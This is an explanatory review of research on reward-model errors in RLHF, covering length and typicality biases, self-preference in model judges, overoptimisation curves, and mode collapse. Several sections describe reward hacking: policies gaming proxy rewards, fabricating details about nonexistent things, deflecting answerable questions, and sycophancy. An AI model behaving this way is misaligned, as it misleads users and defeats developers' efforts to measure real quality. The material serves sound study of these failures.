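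The study had no human judgements of these matched pairs, but it did have votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. The answers those users preferred contained more lists and bold text than the ones they rejected. GPT-4 showed the same preferences, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, for which people showed no such preference. If GPT-4 labels the comparisons and a reward model learns from them to reward emojis, the mistake is GPT-4's and counts as rater error. For bold text, the evidence can't separate the two kinds of error, because the votes don't control for answer quality.

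### Length and expressed confidence

Length is the most studied of these features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises the main evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets and that RLHF can greatly amplify a slight preference for length. In the Chatbot Arena votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat assistants, the averages were 325 and 239. Some of the reward for length is deserved. Two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made the reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

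Later results show that the preference can also be for shorter answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers on mathematical problems, even though the data marked all the answers as preferred. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so difficulty may explain part of this. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding surface features that predict labels, found similar variation within RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In one part, length and formatting mostly predicted rejection. In another, which tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate features predicted the label.

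A fixed preference for length in reward models would not produce this pattern, so the direction of the preference probably depends on the data. Whether the preference is an error depends on the case. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people rejected the padding, which suggests reward-model error. In ordinary votes, longer answers may win because they are more complete or because raters mistake length for thoroughness, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

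There is less evidence on confident wording. *Reward Bias Substitution* names expressed confidence and sycophancy as the features most likely to be entangled with length, so a reward model penalised for relying on one may rely more on another. In the closest controlled test, Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues measured preferences for affirmative tone. GPT-4 Turbo chose the affirmative version in 89% of matched pairs, while the other models ranged from 21% to 85%. Winning answers in the Chatbot Arena votes were also slightly more affirmative. But an answer can sound agreeable without overstating certainty. Without human judgements of the same pairs, these results also can't separate rater error from reward-model error.

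### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so its scores may partly reflect the language model's probabilities. Answers that the language model makes probable could then earn a higher reward even if no rater favoured them.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also tried versions asking for the "best" and the "worst" thing. More frequent English words tended to score higher. The tendency was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst".

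Positive words are common in English, which could explain the result for the two positive questions. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the tendency to favour common words remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They compare it to the mere-exposure effect and suspect that it carries over from the base model. But raters with a typicality bias could also have introduced it through the training data. A common word may also be a better one-word answer than an obscure one, and word frequency is not the same as predictability.

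*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, comes closer to identifying the source by comparing reward models built on two base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher than the Llama-based models did, and the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher. The pattern reversed across 27 negatively worded versions, such as one asking for the worst thing ever. The base models' log-probabilities showed the same split.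 When the researchers trained new reward models with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and was hard to remove.

This difference is reward-model error, because the comparisons were the same and two reward models that disagree about what the raters prefer can't both be right. The result also suggests a second possible origin for the typicality term in *Verbalized Sampling*. A reward of the form h(y) + α × log ref(y) could arise because raters like probable answers, or because the reward model partly retains the probabilities it started with. The HelpSteer estimate of α is unaffected because it came directly from human ratings, but a reward model trained on those ratings could end up with a larger α than the raters have.

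How much larger is unknown, because the study compares two groups of words in one-word answers, and a difference between two base models does not measure how much either favours probable text in general. Inheritance could also explain some of the preference for length and vagueness that the Skywork sample left unexplained, but neither study tested that.

### Model judges and probable text

Developers often use a language model as the judge, either to label comparisons or to score answers directly. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already voted on. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's.

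The researchers suspected that the judges were responding to familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when a text is predictable to the model. For most of the judges they could test, the answer with the lower perplexity won more often, and in four of the original eight this tendency was stronger than in the human votes. Later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave the same result. The comparison with human votes matters because predictable answers may also be better, and the votes should reflect at least some of that.

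Wataoka and colleagues then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose the lower-perplexity answer about equally often in both groups. They concluded that models favour their own answers because those answers are predictable to them. They could not check this for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, because they had no access to its perplexities.

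This conclusion combines two claims that need different tests. If a judge prefers predictable text, it will choose the more predictable of two answers that other models wrote. If it prefers its own text, it will choose its own answer over another model's even when both are equally predictable. Most of the 2026 studies test whether the first preference explains the second.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used programming problems, where unit tests show whether a program works. They counted how often a judge said a program had passed a test that it had failed, and divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for unrelated models' programs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of programs that were most predictable to the judge, the ratio was 1.48, so predictability did not fully explain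 the preference. For medical conversations, the ratio was only 1.03.

The judges' guesses about authorship separated the cases more clearly. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it did not recognise. This supports recognition over familiarity as the explanation, but not decisively. A judge's own programs may be the most predictable even within the top quarter, and a judge may recognise its work partly because that work is predictable.

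In Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, then rated one another's sets. The models' habits were recognisable enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Labelling a set as the judge's "own selection" rather than another model's raised its score by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had chosen it.

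Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But they did not measure perplexity, and because every set drew on the same sentences, they had removed most of the differences in wording that could make one text more predictable than another. The label effect shows that judges can favour a text because of its supposed authorship alone, but they may still respond to predictability when texts differ.

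The evidence for familiarity is stronger where wording does differ. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of models judge answers from all four, without letting any model judge its own. An answer received about 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its writer's family than from the other judges. When the researchers controlled for each answer's predictability to the judge, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They rightly describe this as an association. Answers from the judge's own family were on average twice as probable per token, so the control may have absorbed some of the family effect simply because predictability partly identifies the family.

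Model judges can also share a preference for text that none of them wrote. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model descriptions of the same products, films and research papers. GPT-4's product descriptions won 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model judging, against 36% with human judges. Models' additional preference for their own descriptions averaged only 1.9 percentage points, which is compatible with zero, and the experiment would very probably have detected an effect of five points. Familiarity would explain the shared preference if model-written text is predictable to other models, but Żatuchin had no perplexity measurements to test this.

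*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) measured the link between predictability and preference for a judge comparing answers in different languages. The correlation between lower perplexity and the judge's preference was only 0.3 to 0.4, and a bias towards English remained when perplexity was equal, so predictability is one of several influences.

Together, the 2026 results weaken the claim that models favour their own answers because those answers are familiar. They cast much less doubt on the finding that matters for typicality, which is that several judges favoured predictable answers more than people did, including answers the judges had not written. When such a judge labels the comparisons, this extra preference is rater error, and a perfect reward model would learn it. When a reward model trained on human choices shows the same extra preference, it is reward-model error, and the tests on one-word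 answers suggest that some of it comes from the base model.

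## How optimisation raises the score without raising quality

A reward model's mistakes do more damage the harder developers optimise against it. Early in training, answers that score higher are usually better. Later, more of each gain in score comes from the model's mistakes, and quality can fall.

### Human ratings rise and then fall

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) traced this pattern with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a reward model on labellers' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained policies against an early version of it. They varied the KL coefficient so that some policies stayed close to the reference model and others moved far from it. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

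Light optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that the labellers liked better. With heavier optimisation, their approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher scores received lower human ratings. Quality was measured by the labellers' preferences, which the reward model was meant to predict, so the drop was due to errors in the reward model.

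Careless labelling is an unlikely explanation. After the trouble with copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' study, the team gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

Other measures of quality also became less reliable on optimised text. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate examples. On summaries from the preference-trained models, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, while the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time.

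The rate at which log-probability under the imitation-trained model matched labellers' choices also fell to 50% or below, so labellers no longer tended to choose the more typical of two summaries. They may still have had a typicality bias, because the researchers measured probability under the model that preference training was meant to improve on. The less probable summaries may have been better, and that difference in quality could hide a preference for familiar wording.

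### The gold-model experiment

Drawing such a curve precisely takes a great many human judgements. In the founding experiment on overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead of human raters. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

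Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*).

With both methods, gold reward rose and then fell as the responses moved away from the reference model. Two formulas described the curves well. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward is

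best-of-n: d × (α_bon − β_bon × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α_RL − β_RL × ln d)

Each α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and each β sets how quickly the losses build up. Gao and colleagues estimated all four numbers from their measurements. These numbers are unrelated to the KL coefficient β, which a developer chooses, and to the typicality weight α in *Verbalized Sampling*.

For best-of-n sampling, the number of draws n fixes the KL divergence at ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α_bon = 1 and β_bon = 0.25, the gain is d − 0.25d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The gain peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 148 draws.

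| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the best of 60,000 responses is about as good as the best of four, but its proxy score is much higher because proxy scores keep growing roughly in proportion to d.

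Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

After its peak, gold reward declines more slowly under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling. Whatever the coefficients, the gain in the best-of-n formula falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with about 7.4 times in the reinforcement-learning formula. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the reference model to achieve the same gain, so the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement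 learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Larger proxies showed less overoptimisation. Their fitted β values were smaller and changed smoothly enough with proxy size for the researchers to predict the peak gold reward. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times in training made no difference, so the benefit came from having new ones. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

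The KL coefficient was zero in most of the reinforcement-learning runs. When the researchers added a KL penalty, gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would have. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why noise is not enough

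Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward is due to chance. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus random noise unrelated to quality. The highest-scoring response will then tend to be a good one that also had favourable noise. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If gold reward and noise both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected gold reward of a response with a given proxy score is

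proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. When the variances are equal, half of any proxy score is real. If each variance is 1, the best of 16 responses has an average proxy score of 2.5 and an average gold reward of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. A noiseless proxy would have found responses with gold rewards of 1.8 and 3.2. Noise therefore makes optimisation less productive, but gold reward keeps rising, because it is always the same positive fraction of the proxy score.

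This conclusion depends on extreme noise being rare enough. For example, a reward model might score responses exactly except for a glitch that adds a random bonus of between 100 and 10,000 points to one response in a thousand, regardless of quality. The highest-scoring of 100 responses then has an average gold reward of about 2.3, because there is probably no glitch among them. With 1,000 responses the average drops to about 1.2, and with 10,000 it is close to zero, because the winner is almost always the response with the largest bonus, and its quality is no better than average.

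Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of optimisation depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If errors are independent of quality and light-tailed (large ones are extremely rare), stronger optimisation can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. If errors are heavy-tailed (large ones are less rare), selecting for ever higher scores can return quality to its starting level. A KL penalty may not prevent this, because a policy can get a very high average reward by very occasionally producing a hugely overrated response, which hardly changes its KL divergence.

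Even then, quality only falls back to its starting level. If the noise is independent of quality, a better response is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Optimisation can make responses worse than they were at the start only if the errors depend on what the responses are like.

Heavy tails do not seem to be the usual problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens that one of these models would badly overrate. The best string scored only about two points above the average response, and it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would give a policy a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the reference model. But they think errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

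Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to relationships that hold among ordinary responses but break down among unusual ones. Suppose no answer in the training comparisons exceeds 200 words, and up to this length longer answers explain more. A reward model could learn to add the same amount to the score for every extra word. Once the policy writes 600-word answers that make the advice hard to find, each additional word makes the answer worse but still raises the score. The researchers call this extremal Goodhart and link it to the β terms in their formulas, but they did not run an experiment to separate it from other causes.

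### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the KL coefficient. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

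As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Many of the models allowed to diverge furthest did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a best-of-n curve fitted about equally well, so these results can't show which formula is right.

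DPO adjusts the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, but the data don't determine their combined probability. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to the rice question and another prefers answer B, and the reference model finds A and B equally probable. DPO then fits the data best when the policy keeps them equally probable. A policy that gives each answer 50% of the time fits the data just as well as one that gives each 1% of the time and gives answer C, which no rater has seen, the other 98%.

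Rafailov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small artificial task with a single comparison between two sequences. All three methods lowered the probability of both sequences and raised the probability of sequences outside the data. In the summarisation experiments, the quality of a DPO or SLiC model's summaries had little or no relation to how accurately its implicit reward picked the preferred answer.

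Length explained some of the behaviour. The implicit rewards of weaker models followed length much more closely than those of stronger ones. But correcting for length during training did not remove the rise and fall, so the models must also have been exploiting something else.

All of these win rates are based on GPT-4's judgements. The decline shows that the policies moved away from what GPT-4 rates highly, which may differ from what the people who labelled the comparisons wanted.

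### What a thousand times more data buys

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the peak of the curve, but no tidy formula described by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain is roughly

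σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

This formula takes the smaller of two limits. First, a policy that may move only K nats can't concentrate enough on the best responses to raise average reward by more than σ√(2K), even if every reward is known exactly. Second, the data are limited. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and provide no information about responses outside the comparisons. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

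If every comparison is relevant to the prompt (p = 1), the formula gives:

| Comparisons | KL budget the data can support (nats) | Largest gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 5.3 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the largest gain by a factor of 1.41, the square root of 2, but only if the developer also doubles the KL budget. If the budget stays at 6.9 nats, the extra comparisons add nothing. Data helps more when relevant comparisons are scarce. If p is 1%, the same increase takes the number of relevant comparisons from 10 to 10,000 and doubles the largest gain.

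Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √M and 57.1% for one proportional to M. The √(ln M) curve fit nearly as well when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

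The evidence for slow growth is therefore strong, but it is less certain that the growth follows the square root of ln M. Growth proportional to ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

The law also has a narrower scope than Gao and colleagues' curves, because it concerns only how high gold reward can get. In the idealised model, when a policy optimises the best possible proxy, gold reward reaches a plateau and stays there. Real proxies generalise from features such as length, so they can score responses that nobody compared, but they can also err in the same direction on many responses at once.

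### A plateau, and two bad habits

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what policies do to earn proxy reward that gold reward does not back. They call this unbacked reward "rent", a term borrowed from economics. If a policy gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward and 1.2 of gold reward, 40% of its proxy gain is rent.

The researchers built policies and proxies on small Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and trained every policy for 600 steps of reinforcement learning. The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models, which had also labelled the comparisons used to train the proxies. The Qwen proxy was trained on fewer comparisons than the Llama proxy so that both would be equally accurate, and each picked the preferred response in 79.8% of held-out pairs.

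By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. This share was far smaller early on, and in one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Gold reward in that run peaked at step 370 but then stayed flat, and across the main runs it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but their evidence is thin. Stronger penalties nearly eliminated the drop after the peak, but a run with a weaker penalty dropped by 0.067 standard deviations, within the range of the main runs. A plateau of this length could also precede a decline. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, a policy still has 92% of its peak gain when its KL divergence is twice what it was at the peak.

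A sharper fall can happen even with a KL penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with a form of DPO in which a model judge repeatedly compares new pairs of the policy's own stories. A separate gold judge rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess. In one run the rating fell from a peak of 803 to 501, so the gold judge would be expected to choose the peak version over the later one about 85% of the time. Other runs lost little. Within the range tested, smaller KL coefficients, which weaken the penalty, mostly led to higher gold ratings, so stronger optimisation does not always mean overoptimisation.

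Wang and colleagues tested what the policies had learned by asking them 300 factual questions and 300 questions about things that do not exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest reply to a question in the second set would be that the model can't verify that the thing exists.

| Policy | Reward model | Proxy gain that was unbacked | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
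|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details almost every time. Those trained against the Llama reward model mostly deflected, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. They invented much less, but this doesn't show that they were more honest, because they also deflected questions that have answers. The trained Llama policy got 2% of the factual questions right, compared with 35% before training.

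Neither reward model could check facts, but they rewarded different things instead. In the untrained policies' responses, the Qwen reward model scored confident inventions about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, although the inventions' gold reward was much lower. The Llama reward model showed no such preference among the Qwen policy's responses. It did favour the Llama policy's inventions, yet training against it cut them from 95% to 30%, presumably because deflection scored higher still. A reward model's scores for a policy's initial responses therefore don't fully predict what it will learn to do.

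Accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't reveal the problem either, because it was the same for both. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak gold rating than policies trained with the verdict-only judges. A few percentage points of accuracy matter less than how easily a policy can produce the responses that a judge gets wrong.

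Sycophancy behaved differently from invention. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both reward models gave about the same score to responses that adopted it and responses that did not, although gold reward was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower for those that did. Much of the reward for sycophantic responses was therefore not matched by gold reward, yet training hardly changed how often the policies followed the user's suggestion. The formula for the optimal policy predicts this, because optimisation amplifies a mistake only if the mistaken response scores higher than the alternatives. We can't infer from this result what happens when a reward model favours agreement.

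Compared with the gold reward, all the study's proxies overrated typical responses, meaning those to which their own base model assigned high probability. Because the labels came from the gold models, this excess is reward-model error. It supports the suspicion that reward models retain some of their base model's probabilities. More data reduces part of this error. In best-of-64 selection, the unbacked share fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

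### Why a gold model cannot reveal rater error

A gold model learns from preferences, so it inherits the errors of the people or models that supplied them. Suppose raters had favoured answer B, which says that the rice is usually fine. A gold model trained on their choices might give B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, although only A helps the user. If training raises the share of responses recommending B from 60% to 100%, average gold reward rises from 0.6 to 1. The experiment would show steady improvement and no overoptimisation, even though the share of users who got good advice fell from 40% to zero.

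Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out rater error. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Aouad and colleagues' law and Stiennon and colleagues' curve have the same limitation. Measuring reward-model error against people's judgments is more realistic, but it can't reveal a mistake that those people share.

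Wang and colleagues could classify sycophancy as raising the score without raising quality only because the gold models they used to measure quality happened to score it low. If those models had scored agreement highly, the same responses would have looked like real improvements.

Gold models can also understate reward-model error. If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistakes, as related models may, the policy can exploit those mistakes while both scores rise. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human raters. Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against judges from other model families, which agreed with it on about 85% of pairs, but all the models may have learned similar preferences from similar data.

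The gold model must also judge text unlike any it was trained on. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit votes on human-written stories, and it agreed with those votes 79% of the time. Nobody knows how well it judges stories from a heavily optimised policy. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, since each story may be good by itself.

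The researchers also had a different, larger model compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. The gold judge rated policies trained by the verdict-only judges clearly higher at their peaks in both of the settings they checked. The other model preferred those policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. So few comparisons could have missed a moderate advantage, but a large gain on one learned judge may be much smaller on another, and neither result shows which stories human readers would have preferred.

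## Why trained models give narrower, more predictable answers

Training can narrow the range of a model's answers even while each answer stays good. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chat model that is asked five times for a joke about coffee and gives the same reply each time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

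Preference-trained models tend to give a narrow range of answers even when many others would do as well. Zhang and colleagues trace this narrowing, or mode collapse, to raters' slight preference for familiar wording. It could also arise without that preference. Optimisation can magnify any small majority among raters, and models may already have learned a narrow range from the example answers they imitated before preference training.

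### How a typicality bias sharpens the distribution

Zhang and colleagues' argument combines two formulas. The optimal policy is ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and under a typicality bias the reward r(y) is h(y) + α × log ref(y) + ε. Putting the second into the exponential in the first gives

exp(r(y)/β) = exp(h(y)/β) × ref(y)^(α/β) × exp(ε/β)

The middle factor appears because exp(k × log x) equals x^k. The last factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so Z absorbs it. Multiplying by the ref(y) that was already in the formula leaves

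π(y) = ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(h(y)/β) / Z

Equally helpful answers have the same value of exp(h(y)/β), so their probabilities differ only because of the first factor. If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and the answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability towards the answers that were already more probable.

Suppose a reference model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and rescaling them to add up to one gives 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. With an exponent of 6.7, the first joke's share would be 96.6%. This happens even if everyone finds the jokes equally funny, because the typicality term increases the share of the joke that was already most common, and a smaller β strengthens this effect.

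The derivation uses one model both as the starting point of training and as the measure of typicality. In practice, the reference model has usually been trained to imitate example answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models. When the two models differ, the first factor becomes ref(y) × base(y)^(α/β), which shifts the policy towards the responses the base model makes most probable, even where the reference model favours different ones.

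### Is the measured bias large enough?

The formula gives an exponent of 6.7 for β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, the value Zhang and colleagues estimated from HelpSteer. But that α applies to the average log-probability per token. To apply it to the total log-probability of a 200-token answer, it has to be divided by 200, which gives about 0.003. The exponent is then only about 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.57 at β = 0.005.

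| Length of each joke | β | Exponent | Shares of the three jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 200 tokens | 0.1 | 1.03 | 50.5%, 29.8%, 19.7% |
| 200 tokens | 0.005 | 1.57 | 59.3%, 26.6%, 14.1% |
| 200 tokens | 0.001 | 3.85 | 85.5%, 12.0%, 2.5% |
| 20 tokens | 0.1 | 1.29 | 54.7%, 28.4%, 16.9% |
| 20 tokens | 0.005 | 6.7 | 96.6%, 3.2%, 0.2% |

These figures are a rough calculation from the published estimate, and Zhang and colleagues do not report them. The calculation assumes that all answers have the same length, since otherwise the average per token is not a fixed multiple of the total. It also assumes that the developer keeps the reward on the scale used to estimate α, because doubling every reward would have the same effect as halving β. The rows for 20 tokens are less reliable, because the estimate came from chatbot answers in general and may not hold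 for one-line jokes.

On this calculation, the measured bias would barely change the relative probabilities of three long jokes that started out about equally likely, unless the KL penalty was very weak. The bias matters more when answers differ a lot in typicality. In the HelpSteer pairs with equal correctness, one standard deviation was about 0.62 nats per token, or 124 nats over 200 tokens. At β = 0.1, the typicality term multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by more than 30, although raters preferred it by only 1.42 to 1. The bias could therefore make unusual kinds of answer much rarer, but it is a weaker explanation for why a model keeps giving one of several answers that started out about equally likely.

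The formula also predicts that the answers to which the base model assigns the highest probability should dominate. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model asked to name a US state keeps returning to a few, such as California and Texas. Valparaíso fits less well, since ordinary text would suggest other cities first. Names such as Elara and Elias also fit less well. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that certain names appear in models' stories orders of magnitude more often than in human writing. These cases don't refute the theory, because a base model might still assign "Elara" a high probability after the opening of a certain kind of fantasy story, but a preference for familiar wording is not the obvious explanation for them.

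### A perfect reward model can still favour the majority

The derivation treats the three jokes as exactly tied, but real raters would seldom produce an exact tie. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses, where 51% of raters prefer the first. A perfect reward model scores the first response 0.04 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 51/49. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward produces the first response every time.

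A penalty reduces this effect by an amount that depends on β. If the reference model gives the two responses equally often, the optimal policy gives the first one 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, because the policy almost completely ignores the minority.

For long answers with similar starting probabilities, this effect can be much larger than the typicality bias. For the first two jokes in the table, at 200 tokens and β = 0.005, the typicality term multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 1.3, while a 51–49 preference for the first would multiply them by about 3,000.

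Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty, partly because it preserves the reference model's biases. If the reference model gave the first of two responses 80% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 would give it 81% of the time, even though the raters are nearly evenly split. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus makes the optimal policy match the raters' split exactly. In their experiments, a version of this method reduced the KL divergence between the policies' and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

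*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting it. The two accounts are compatible. Maximising average reward concentrates the policy on the highest-reward answer. The penalty limits this, but it does so by pulling the policy back towards the reference model, whose distribution of answers may have little to do with how raters' preferences are split.

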